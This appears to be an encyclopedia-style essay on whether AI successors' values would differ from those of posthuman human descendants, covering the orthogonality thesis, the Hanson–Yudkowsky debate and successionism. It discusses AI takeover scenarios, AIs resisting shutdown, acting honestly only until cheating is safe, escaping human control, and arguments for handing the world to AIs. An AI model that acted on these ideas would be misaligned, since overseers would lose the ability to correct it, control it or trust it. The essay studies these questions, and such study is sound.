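# Posthuman descendants and AI successors: whether their values would differ from ours in degree or in kind

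## What the question asks

Humans as they are today may not run the far future. Artificial intelligence could run it instead, or our own descendants could, after generations of altering their bodies and minds with drugs, gene editing and implants, or of copying themselves into computers. A person from our time would probably find either future strange, and in both would meet beings who did not care about things that matter a great deal to people now. Yet many people who could accept a future run by our descendants regard one run by AI as a catastrophe. The question is whether AI minds would differ from us in kind, while our descendants would differ only in degree, or whether AI minds would only differ more, in the same ways that our descendants will anyway.

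Both futures have advocates. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wants people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host marvelled that his guests, who all worked in AI, belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their consciousness instead. Successionists, by contrast, hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. Torres, a critic of both camps, describes their dispute as one about lineage in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). One camp wants successors who are transformed versions of human beings, and the other would accept machines that people built from scratch and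 that then displaced us.

### Values, divergence and drift

*Posthuman descendants* are beings who come from humans by reproduction, modification or copying and have changed so much that they are no longer human in the ordinary sense. *AI successors* are artificial minds, built or trained rather than born or copied from a brain, that come to direct the future in place of humans. The distinction depends on descent, not material, so a copy of a person's brain running on a computer counts as a posthuman descendant, and a robot does not become one by having a convincing human body.

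Here, a *value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) calls these "final goals" and distinguishes them from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. The difference is easy to miss in conversation. *Tales from the Drift Wars* (Lantz) recounts an exchange between the researcher Katja Grace and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Grace likes broccoli and would not mind coming to like some other food instead, but she would mind losing the underlying wish to have food she likes. Hanson asked which change of values did worry her, and she suggested AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson replied that people already want profit. But most people want it for what it buys, while an AI that wanted only profit would want it for its own sake, a value that few humans hold.

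Values also differ from behavior. Bostrom points out that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence, because it can then go on working toward the goal. An AI that resisted shutdown would therefore not have to love life, and an AI that is kind to customers does not have to care about them. (Nor does a waiter, who may be kind for the tips.)

*Value divergence* is how far an agent's values are from what present humans want, or from what they would want on reflection. These two baselines can give very different distances. In an essay on Hanson's views, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Aristotle, who defended slavery. Our rejection of slavery is far from what Aristotle wanted. On one traditional view, though, he would have changed his mind if someone had explained to him why slavery is wrong, so our values are close to what he would have wanted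 on reflection. *Endorsement on reflection* is the approval a person would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through.

*Value drift* is change in values over time that is not caused by better reasons or evidence. The end of slavery was drift if it happened because industrial economies had less use for slavery, however glad we are of the result, but not if argument caused it. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. An artificial agent with a definite final goal would have a reason to keep it from changing, since its future self will pursue the goal only if it still has it. Posthuman descendants and AI successors may therefore differ in how much their values keep changing as well as in their initial values, so comparing them at a single date could mislead.

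### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* applies to any possible agent, and it implies that neither posthuman descendants nor AI successors need come to want good things simply because they are highly intelligent. A very high level of intelligence could go with "more or less any final goal", including counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except that he never cares about any that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom allows some weak exceptions. A very stupid system might be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain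 intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely an AI is to have strange goals, and it does not imply that engineers could easily install whatever goal they chose.

### Three meanings of "a difference of kind"

If the difference is one of degree, the values of posthuman descendants and AI successors diverge from ours on the same scale and through the same sorts of causes, and may differ only in how far they diverge. "A difference of kind" is harder to define, because people use it for at least three claims.

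One, about *worth*, is that the gap between the successors' values and ours is so large that their future is worthless to us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably be disastrous, made this case to Hanson in a 2008 exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Naively, he wrote, if very few agents in a future share your utility function (the ranking of outcomes that your wants imply), that future "will have very little utility from your perspective". The remark applies whether or not those agents are machines.

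Another claim, about *reach*, is that AI successors could hold values that no line of human descendants would arrive at. Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the usual picture, a map of possible minds on which humans are a tiny dot and some AIs lie outside even the region that posthumans could grow into. But if descendants can rewrite their own minds at will, they could adopt almost any values, even those of the sand-counter. The claim therefore has content only if it is about the values that human lineages would plausibly arrive at.

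The remaining claim is that the values have a different kind of *origin*. Natural selection, upbringing and culture produced human values. Bostrom notes that an intelligent alien would at least have been shaped by natural selection too, and so might well have motives to do with food, injury, offspring or reputation, whereas an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". On this measure, an alien that shares no ancestor with us could be closer to us than a machine that humans built.

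Either of these claims can be true without the other. Suppose a team of engineers builds an AI that permanently wants, for its own sake, exactly what the team's members would want on reflection. (Hanson described such an AI in 2008 as what he took Yudkowsky to be hoping for.) The AI had no ancestors or childhood and has never been hungry, so its values have an entirely different origin from ours, but the future it makes could still be as good, by the team's standards, as any future could be. Conversely, human values could keep their ordinary origin, with children learning from parents, but drift over ten thousand years until nobody alive wants anything we would recognise as worth having.

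So an argument that AI values have a strange origin is evidence, but not proof, that an AI future would be bad. Its strength depends on how reliably strange origins lead to worthless results. For anyone who cares mainly about how good the future is, reach and origin matter only as evidence of worth, unless descent from us has value in itself.

### The hard cases

Three kinds of mind fit the division between descendants and AI badly.

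A *brain emulation* (Hanson's word is "em") is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person did. Although it is artificial, it counts as a posthuman descendant because it is a copy. Bostrom expects that an accurate emulation might inherit the motives of its human original and might keep some of them even after upgrades had made it superintelligent, but he warns that the copying or the upgrades could corrupt them. In 2008, Hanson also forecast AIs that later engineers would make by moving the contents of emulated minds into new mental architectures. Such a mind is partly copied and partly constructed, so no definition will fix the exact point at which it stopped being a descendant and became an AI.

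The heavily edited human raises the opposite difficulty. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) describes a woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her aging. She "is still someone's daughter", and she still votes and grieves. Hughes, a bioethicist who has long defended human enhancement, concludes that the line between human and posthuman is arbitrary. He is persuasive about this woman, but her treatments restore or prolong abilities without changing what she cares about. Editing could also change values. If parents had a child altered never to feel grief, or never to become attached to anyone, the child would have human ancestors, but that lack would have been designed, so that part of the child's mind would have more in common in origin with a hand-built AI than with its grandparents.

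The most important case in practice is an AI trained on human writing. Developers make a language model by adjusting a very large network of numbers until it predicts human text well, and then train it further to behave as they wish. Nobody copied it from a brain, so it counts as a possible AI successor. But human values shaped nearly all of that text, so the model's origin is neither clearly ours nor clearly foreign. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson counts culture among our "genes" and argues that AIs are "literally our descendants", because we are giving them tendencies "to express and value" such things as laughter, friendship, law and liberty. Text full of friendship will certainly teach a model to express friendship, but the model may not come to value it. Most of the disagreement about present-day AI is about whether models value what they have learned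 to express.

### Where the question came from

The comparison of AI with children goes back to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec estimated the computing done by the human retina, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and concluded that machines would match the brain in about forty years. He expected culture to pass directly from machine to machine after that, with no need of human bodies. The book describes a human race pushed aside by its "own artificial progeny". Seven years later, in a *Wired* interview excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec called robots "a continuation of us". He said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults, which is consistent with the book only if robots count as "us".

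Moravec's calm rested partly on an assumption about engineering. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave in April 2026, he came to see machines as humanity's children when he believed that people would write every nuance of the machines' motives into their code. Neural networks do not allow that, because they learn from data. He still thinks that humans will have to make way for the machines.

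Hanson and Yudkowsky took up this question in late 2008 on a blog they shared. They argued mostly about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world. But on December 9 Hanson tried to find the root of their disagreement in a post about what each of them hoped to hand on to the future. He described a long accumulation of innovations in cells, minds and economies, which would pass through emulations to AIs, and wrote that "our beliefs and values should continue to change" along the way. Yudkowsky objected that the post misdescribed his position. He also asked Hanson for an example of such a change, and whether there were any he would refuse to accept. Hanson suggested that emulations might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them lived on, which did not seem terrible to him. He added that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wished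 it to be. His example is a fair one, but the change is mild, and he did not say whether there were any changes he would refuse.

Hanson gave the comparison its present form on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in May 2023, when he advised readers who wanted to appreciate a future with AI to consider a future without it. He argues that human descendants would drift very far from our values even if nobody ever built an AI, so AI successors differ from them only in degree. Successionists go further and regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, to which we should hand over the world even if we then die out. Nate Soares stresses in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that developers grow AIs rather than craft them. He and his colleague Yudkowsky answer that this process can produce drives from a far wider range than any line of evolved minds would reach, and that almost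 none of that range holds anything we would value. Carlsmith suspects that Yudkowsky's premises prove more than he wants, because if small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, most human descendants would ruin it too. Hughes emphasizes how the change happens. He argues that people who enhance themselves gradually stay bound to everyone else by family, law and shared weakness, while machine minds would have to earn the trust that such people already have.

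## Hanson's argument that human descendants would be unaligned too

AI researchers call an AI *aligned* if it wants what the people responsible for it want. Hanson argued in 2023 that our own descendants will be unaligned by that standard too, and that this should make people who fear AI almost as worried about a future without it. He had already expressed doubt in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would.

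### Three assumptions about cultural change

Hanson first assumes that humans are culturally plastic, meaning that the same child would grow up to want quite different things in a different society. In the 2023 conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson called this the main lesson of anthropology and said that values have changed on gender, family, work and religion. When Katja Grace suggested that people have at least always cared about happiness, he answered that ancient people cared about it much less than we do.

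Hanson also assumes that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a rate that roughly follows technological and economic change. When people's circumstances change, the values that do well in the new circumstances spread. Foragers who took up farming ended up with what he calls farmer values, such as obedience and respect for hierarchy. Wealth has eased the pressure to hold those values, so we now keep farmer values at work but have values closer to those of foragers at home. He thinks argument plays little part in these changes. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that a change in values typically comes at the end of a fight between factions, and the winners then explain why everyone should be glad of the result. That would make past changes look like progress to later generations, whether or not they were.

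Hanson's argument depends most on his third assumption, that the rate of technological and economic change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a critic who shares Yudkowsky's fears, quotes a slightly more cautious version, in which the transition comes sometime in the next few centuries and takes about a decade. The world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, would then double every few months. Hanson's evidence is that such jumps have happened before. According to figures Lantz reports, 20,000 years ago the economy doubled every 250,000 years, and a few centuries ago it doubled every thousand years, so growth has sped up about 250-fold and then more than 60-fold.

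If cultures change by about the same amount each time the economy doubles, faster growth would mean faster cultural change. At fifty times the present rate, the economy would double every 3.6 months, or fifty times in fifteen years. Fifty doublings take 750 years at today's pace, so a person who lived through those fifteen years would end them among people whose outlook was as far from their own as ours is from that of the thirteenth century. Hanson adds that if the two groups came into conflict, the newcomers would be the stronger side.

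Hanson's argument is weakest where it links growth to values. Nobody has a measure of how much culture changes each time the economy doubles. Hanson told Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, that the same rate of economic change disturbed society more a hundred years ago, when people were leaving the countryside for the cities, than it does now, when much of the change happens out of sight. If so, growth could speed up a great deal without making values change much faster. Children also need nearly twenty years to grow up, however fast the economy doubles, and this must slow any change that depends on upbringing. Brain emulations would escape that limit, because a fast enough computer could run them faster than a brain. They may also be the most likely way to get a fiftyfold jump without AI. (Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, told Hanson he found it hard to imagine technology that kept advancing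 but never toward AI.) So the descendants in Hanson's future without AI would probably be emulations, which are very different from the grandchildren most people picture.

People would not always reject very different values on reflection. History is good evidence that values change a lot, but much weaker evidence that people who held the old values would be appalled by the new ones after reflection. Hanson gave Mowshowitz a list of things that ancient people would dislike about us, including that we neglect their gods and elders, readily talk back to authority and are promiscuous. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient religion was practical, and that a worshipper of Apollo who saw that the worship no longer served a purpose would not mind giving it up. He said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson replied that people do not experience their attitudes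 to marriage, war or death as merely practical. Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us after reflection, though he thinks Hanson's general point is important and uncomfortable.

### How this differs from a sudden AI takeover

In 2023, Hanson's readers most often said they feared what he and Yudkowsky call *foom*, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everyone and then, with greatly changed values, kills us all. Hanson grants that foom differs in three ways from the future he expects without AI, but he gives little weight to any of them.

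Hanson asks whether it can matter so much that, with foom, our descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. Put that way, the difference probably doesn't matter much, and few of his opponents think it does. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him do not mind that AI minds run on silicon. They worry about how such a mind would acquire its values. Parenting matters to that question because a child acquires its values with a human brain and a human upbringing.

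Foom is also much faster than ordinary change, and Hanson finds the speed implausible. In the AI Impacts interview he said that most innovation consists of many small steps. The best locomotives since about 1800, for example, improved fairly smoothly from year to year. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large step, but said it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing. He also predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks wrong. But progress in small steps can still be very fast, so that forecast does not show that he was wrong about foom.

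Finally, a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of changing people to respect the property of obsolete humans. Without AI, older minds might retire to the margins of society and live on their investments. Hanson thinks this is far from assured in a world that goes through a thousand years of cultural change in a decade.

Even if Hanson is right to discount foom, that would not refute the case Yudkowsky and Soares later made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz stresses that the book relies on neither a sudden leap nor a single AI, and that the AI in its story does not foom. He adds that several rival AIs may be more dangerous than one, since competition leaves less room for error and fewer resources for safety. An AI could also harm people without hating them if it wanted something else more, just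 as people build over a meadow they quite like.

Hanson's three differences also leave out the one most people would mention first, that everybody dies in foom. Ordinary cultural change replaces people with their children, and nobody has to kill the parents. Hanson responds that anyone who thinks AIs would be much less aligned than human descendants must also think the descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, and he asks how sure we are of that. The question is fair because, although children have rarely killed off their parents' generation, even in centuries of rapid change, powerful peoples have often killed weaker ones to whom they had no such ties. Much would depend on whether very fast descendants still thought of us as family.

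### Whether human jobs would keep AIs close to us

Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into two claims: future AIs will be more like us than people fear, and future humans will be less like us than people hope. Cultural change supports only the claim about humans. Hanson bases the claim about AIs on economics, most fully in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette.

Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, under pressure from law and competition. Since the AIs will take over work in a society built for people, he expects developers to make them think and act roughly as humans do, "to fit smoothly into our many roughly-human-shaped social roles". Makers and customers will roughly choose the values implicit in an AI's behaviour. They will see those values at work every day, and can test them by putting the AI in unusual situations. When they get the values wrong,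 they will mostly bear the harm themselves, so they have good reason to look for trouble early. The worst failures would resemble a military coup, or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but do not usually threaten the rest of the world. Where a failure might do so, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. According to Lantz, he also compares the process to raising children, whom we press to act as if they shared our values until eventually they do.

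Hanson also expects incentives, not only their values, to restrain AIs. He writes that economists do not think ingrained altruism is the main reason people so rarely rob and kill each other. Working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their savings. They refrain mainly because they fear punishment, disapproval and becoming the next victims themselves. AIs would have the same reasons to behave. Hanson accepts that AIs might gradually become richer than humans and push us out of the center of civilization. He also accepts that an AI may start to serve itself if its owner cannot follow its work. But firms already have this problem with human managers, and he says that economic research so far does not support the idea that it gets worse as the agent gets smarter.

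Hanson has conceded that an AI not copied from a brain could in principle have any values. He thinks that in practice, and in the shorter run, such AIs will take on roles near humans and roles that humans used to fill. This is a large concession, because it leaves only economic and social pressure to keep AIs' values close to ours. When we press a child to be kind, by contrast, we are working on a brain that already tends toward attachment and shame.

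Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that people will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that the AIs will have values like ours. Employers pay for behavior, whatever motivates it. Suppose a human accountant and an AI both keep honest books. The human would be ashamed to cheat, while the AI is honest because its owner would otherwise replace it, and it needs to stay in use to get something that no human wants. Their clients can't tell the difference, and have little reason to try, until cheating becomes safe. Hanson replies that humans also deceive when they can get away with it, which is why we test them and watch them more closely when conditions change. But a human embezzler usually wants money, comfort or status, and needs a functioning human society to enjoy them, whereas an AI with stranger aims might not need one.

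Carlsmith also objects to Hanson's reliance on law. Penalties restrain people because somebody is strong enough to impose them, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that they would still restrain AIs that held most of the hard power. When Hanson said that competition and law keep corporations in line, whatever they value, Aaronson replied that corporations consist of people who can take the blame, and that laws depend on the culture around them. He gave the example of a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s, who would have wanted to know about more than the laws then in force. Hanson thought that the law could hold AIs accountable too, and that we know many ways to do it but have not yet chosen among them. That may well be true while humans run the courts. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay supports Hanson by suggesting that AIs may have no more reason to unite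 against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. In that case they might want to keep the law to protect themselves from one another, though that law would not have to protect humans.

In a LessWrong discussion of Hanson's essay, readers debated the premise that makers and customers can "roughly choose" an AI's values. One called it the critical crux and agreed with Yudkowsky that current technology cannot do this. Another answered that GPT-4 clearly behaved better after training on human feedback than the raw model had, so its developers must have chosen its values to some extent, unless it was only pretending.

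Even if the pressure works, it may not last. In another post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism will shape the cultures of AIs more strongly than people would let it shape their own. He lists laws that tie AI to human culture among the things that could prevent this, since they would stop "more adaptive AI cultures" from evolving. A reader asked why anybody would want such cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out of the loop. Competition might favor AIs that suit human customers at first, but once AIs did most of the buying and selling, it would favor whatever suited other AIs.

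Hanson does not really deny this. He accepted Mowshowitz's summary of his view, that aligning AI well enough is easy in the short run and guaranteeing its values in the long run is impossible. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, describes the machines Hanson expects as our "deformed and misshapen descendants", which will have something in common with us at least for a while. So the claim that AIs will be close to us applies mainly to early AIs. Hanson complains, with some justification, that people compare the strangest AIs of the far future with present-day humans. But his argument has gaps even when we compare AIs and humans from the same period. Early AIs will share our values only if training and the market can instill them. In the far future, both AIs and human descendants may be very strange, but he gives no reason to think they would be equally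 strange.

### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, Hanson spent the day reading it and replied with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He reduces the book to two arguments. The main one, in his paraphrase, goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection or training shapes what a mind wants under one set of conditions.
2. Knowing this tells you little about what the mind will want under very different conditions, when it is far more powerful.
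3. To get most of the things it could want, it would kill us.
4. So it will kill us.

The examples for the second step come from evolution. Someone who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans would have struggled to predict that they would like ice cream, sucralose (an artificial sweetener) or sex with contraception. The book's other argument, according to Hanson, is that minds that feel joy or embody anything of value are rare among possible minds, so selection or training is unlikely to produce one. A future run by AIs would therefore contain little of value, even for the AIs.

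Hanson objects that these arguments "prove way too much", because nothing in them is specific to AI. Selection and training of some sort will change our descendants too. However we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", we cannot predict what they will want, and they will be much more powerful than we are. The same reasoning would therefore imply that they will kill us and that we must prevent them from ever existing. Hanson adds that if change destroys joy on both sides, it is hard to see why anyone should care who wins.

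The parallel is good for distant descendants but poor for near ones. We do not need the theory of natural selection to work out what humans want, because we are human and can see the result. People long ago left the conditions in which they evolved. They turned out to like ice cream, but they still love their children and laugh at jokes. So the second step has little force against our grandchildren, whose minds will be much like ours. It has more force against an AI that has never been more powerful than the people who trained it, because nobody has seen what it would do with that power. It would also apply to descendants who had rebuilt their own brains several times, because we could infer little about them from what we know about people.

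A commenter on Hanson's post gives a different answer. Most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, the commenter argues, but that does not mean every change to an engine's design will ruin it. Skilled engineers can improve the engine, while random changes to the blueprint will certainly break it. Similarly, good things survive when creatures who care about them deliberately make other creatures who care about them. This answer keeps the argument from condemning every change. But it also implies that a human lineage that merely drifted would lose what we value, and Hanson says drift has been happening all along.

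Hanson had also heard two replies from people who accepted his summary of the book. Some said that AI would change faster than other descendants. He answers that culture should change fairly fast even without AI, and that he does not see why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures experience. Others said that human desires are much less pliable than those of AIs. He sees much less difference, since culture makes us quite pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider changes in human values unimportant because they regard culture as minor compared with DNA. If so, much of the dispute depends on how far culture can change values while genes stay the same.

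Hanson then raises three doubts about the book's premises. One is that joy and happiness are probably common among possible minds, rather than rare as the book assumes. He gives no argument for this. If he is right, it affects whether an AI future would be worth anything, but not whether we would live to see it.

Hanson also doubts the claim that we can predict "nothing at all" about a mind from its selection or training. That claim is stronger than his own paraphrase, which had "little", and stronger than the passages he quotes, one of which calls a mature AI's preferences "complicated, practically impossible to predict". But people do disagree about how much can be predicted, as two commenters did on a January 2026 repost of Hanson's reply. Falk Lieder argued that the liking for ice cream was predictable. Evolution gives animals detectors for things that help them survive, such as sugar,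 and because those detectors check only a few features, anything new with the same features will set them off. He thought researchers could foresee many of the mistakes that AIs will make in the same way. Erich Grunewald replied that this method works for sweeteners but hardly for peacocks' tails, and not at all for poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection. He allowed that Lieder's theory might still predict that trained minds will go wrong somewhere, but anyone about to put such a mind in charge of something would find it much more useful to know where.

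Hanson's last doubt is about Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption that all our influence on an AI comes early and then ends. He thinks there might instead be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward what they like. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares this kind of influence to dog breeding. People bred dogs to be friendly by deciding which dogs could reproduce, and developers, customers and regulators now decide which AIs get built and released. Boudry concludes that AIs are still domesticated. The comparison supports Hanson for as long as that control lasts. Boudry calls an animal feral once it escapes and chooses its own mates, and Hanson does not expect humans to keep control of AIs forever.

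### What "proves too much" can establish

Hanson's objection can show that Yudkowsky and Soares have drawn a bad inference or left a premise unstated, but it cannot show that AI is safe. If a building inspector's argument that a bridge will collapse applies equally to every bridge in the country, including some that have stood for centuries, then something is wrong with the argument, but the bridge may still collapse.

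Hanson's argument also depends on confidence that the parallel conclusion about human descendants is false, but nobody has yet seen our distant descendants. Hanson himself predicted in 2023 that they would be unaligned and might come into conflict with us. His two positions are consistent only if values can be very different from ours without being joyless or murderous, which he evidently believes. Someone who believes that large differences in values do ruin a future can accept both conclusions, and then has to worry about human descendants as well as AI. Carlsmith recognizes that if the values of future humans would drift until their world was worthless to us, anyone who wants the future to have value has a reason to exert more control over it. He is uneasy about this, but he denies that it would amount to brainwashing, because creating one person instead of another doesn't tamper with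 anyone's mind.

If the parallel holds, it is a reason to judge a future run by our descendants and one run by AIs by the same standard, but it does not help estimate how likely AIs are to kill us. A newsletter essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the parallel for this kind of comparison in defending a handover of control to AIs that pursue the good. The essay argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so the possibility that AI would take them somewhere alien is "not a unique downside", and a handover only has to be better than the alternative.

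Yudkowsky and Soares could also repair their argument by adding a premise that is true of AIs and false of human descendants. Hanson told Aaronson that people who fear AI have to believe AIs would evolve beyond all reasonable bounds. He said they also have to believe that, without AI, some core of human nature would keep our descendants within those bounds, whatever technology they used and whatever cultures they developed.

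## The successionist view of AI as humanity's children

Hanson also argues that AIs count among our descendants, and that it is a mistake to fight your own descendants because they are strange. This argument would apply even if AIs turned out stranger than human descendants. Other people who welcome AI as our successor also call it humanity's child or offspring, but they do not all mean the same thing by this, and some of their conclusions contradict each other.

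### What counts as a descendant

Critics told Hanson that calling AIs our "descendants" was a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA and do not belong to our species. He answered in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, that he meant the word literally. In his general account of Darwinian selection, anything that tends to cause similar later things with the same tendency will spread wherever it can, and those later things are its descendants. DNA is one way to produce them and culture is another, and Hanson thinks culture has been the main one in human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. On this view, if you persuade a neighbor to cook as you do, the neighbor is to that extent your descendant.

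This broad definition includes some odd cases, which Hanson accepts. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the pebbles are technically your descendants. They aren't very valuable descendants, because they have almost nothing in common with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that copies itself is also a descendant of its author, and its line may last longer if the author lets it alter its copies. A novel is a descendant of its author too. If it leads other people to write similar novels, those people and their books are also the first author's descendants, although novels need people to reproduce far more than people need novels.

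Hanson thinks some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. The most deserving inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well on these tests because they are already inheriting as much of our culture as they can. But people who fear AI are worried that it will harm our other descendants. An AI that killed our grandchildren would fail the test of doing little harm, so even someone who accepts Hanson's definition has to find out how an AI would behave before deciding to indulge it.

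The definition also requires similarity. An AI with none of our tendencies would be our descendant only as the pebbles are. The dispute is about whether AIs will share our tendencies, so calling them descendants cannot settle it.

Hanson bases his advice about how to treat AIs on the claim that evolved creatures are instinctively wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. In his Quillette essay, he imagines someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth because space is so big that the people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks this is an obvious mistake, because although it may make sense to take sides once both groups exist, until then the space people are simply some of our future descendants. He thinks the same is true of AIs.

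The space analogy is a good answer to a general dislike of whoever comes next, but a poor one to evidence about particular successors. If we learned that the crew of the first ship planned to come back and bomb the Earth, we would have good reason to stop that ship, whatever we thought of space travel. Hanson also allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. That might be a minority in the case of space, but it could be nearly everyone in the case of AI, because human children can move to Mars but can't become AIs, except perhaps by having their brains copied.

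Readers of Hanson's post asked why anyone should care about descendants in his sense. One wrote that instinct and tradition have taught people to care about their biological descendants, but nothing similar has taught them to care about AIs, least of all AIs that cause the biological ones to die out. Another thought that people rarely value descendants as such, but love particular people and care about humanity because of traits that humans share. Hanson could reply that parents love adopted children, so their love does not depend on DNA. But an adopted child clings, laughs and gets frightened at night as other children do, and parents respond to that. Engineers could probably trigger the same love in some people by building an AI that behaved this way, but that would not prove that the AI deserved it.

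Hanson adds that natural selection does not favor putting your own generation ahead of later ones. It does not favor using contraception either, but few people consider that a reason to stop.

### Descent without shared values

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, also counts AIs as our descendants, but he does not require them to resemble us. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) starts from what he calls the Wide Human, a system of people and the languages, institutions and machines that they depend on and that depend on them. The system includes pets, mobile phones and toothbrushes. Something is a *wide human descendant* if it results from a technical process and was caused by part of this system or by an earlier wide human descendant. An AI that people build therefore qualifies, as does any AI that it builds, and so on without limit.

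Roden uses "posthuman" for AIs as well as for altered people. A wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to live and act outside the human system, like a domestic animal that has gone feral. It could then acquire "purposes not set by humans" (Roden 2018, *Disconnection at the Limit*). He claims only that such beings are possible. They might be better than us, worse, or so different that the comparison makes no sense.

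Roden's examples are stranger than anything in Hanson. Descendants who shared their thoughts directly, in some medium richer than language, might stop using language and lose the ability to hold any belief that a sentence could express. Others might have experiences but no sense of being a lasting self, and so might not experience their lives as going well or badly. Either could happen to altered humans as easily as to AIs. In his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, Roden also rejects the idea that any agents descended from humanity must be moral agents of the kind Kant described.

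Roden argues that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because we have a duty to judge what our technology will lead to and nobody can judge posthumans before some exist. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), he had preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because those who change themselves may be able to shape the result. He replies to the objection that things could go terribly wrong by arguing that a rule that forbade every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including a decision to give a technology up. This is a good argument against the strictest kind of caution, but a more moderate rule could still forbid an irreversible experiment if there were good evidence of danger.

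### The claim that AIs will inherit our values

Successionists who call AIs our children make at least three claims. Some say that AIs will inherit our values. Some say that AIs won't, but that we have no grounds to complain because children don't inherit their parents' values either. Others say that likeness to us is the wrong standard for judging a successor, and anyone who accepts this doesn't need the other two claims.

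Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values", as quoted in You On AI Field Guide's *Mind Children*. But he also wrote that a world of self-improving machines would differ from the living world as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry before it, and that a mind hoping to be immortal must constantly adapt from the inside. Values would have to be very durable to survive such changes. He may have meant only that the machines would start out with our values.

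Hanson's version has the same difficulty. In Quillette he argues that when AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass on the love, art, law and so on that we have given them. How much survives depends on how faithfully each generation copies the last. If, for illustration, each generation of AIs kept 95 percent of what the previous one valued and nothing restored the rest, about 8 percent would be left after fifty generations. Human cultures also copy imperfectly, as Hanson readily points out, but AIs may go through fifty generations much sooner.

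### The claim that children have strange values too

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can arrange to prevent succession; that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works; that they won't stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four steps. Sutton acknowledged that they don't show whether the result will be good, and the successors he described could be augmented humans as well as AIs.

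Sutton wants people to feel positive about AI succession. He said that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He did not promise that they would share our values. He asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on (Patel did not think so), and said that children will keep developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. He also thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go our way, when most people have never had much influence over who controls nation states or atom bombs.

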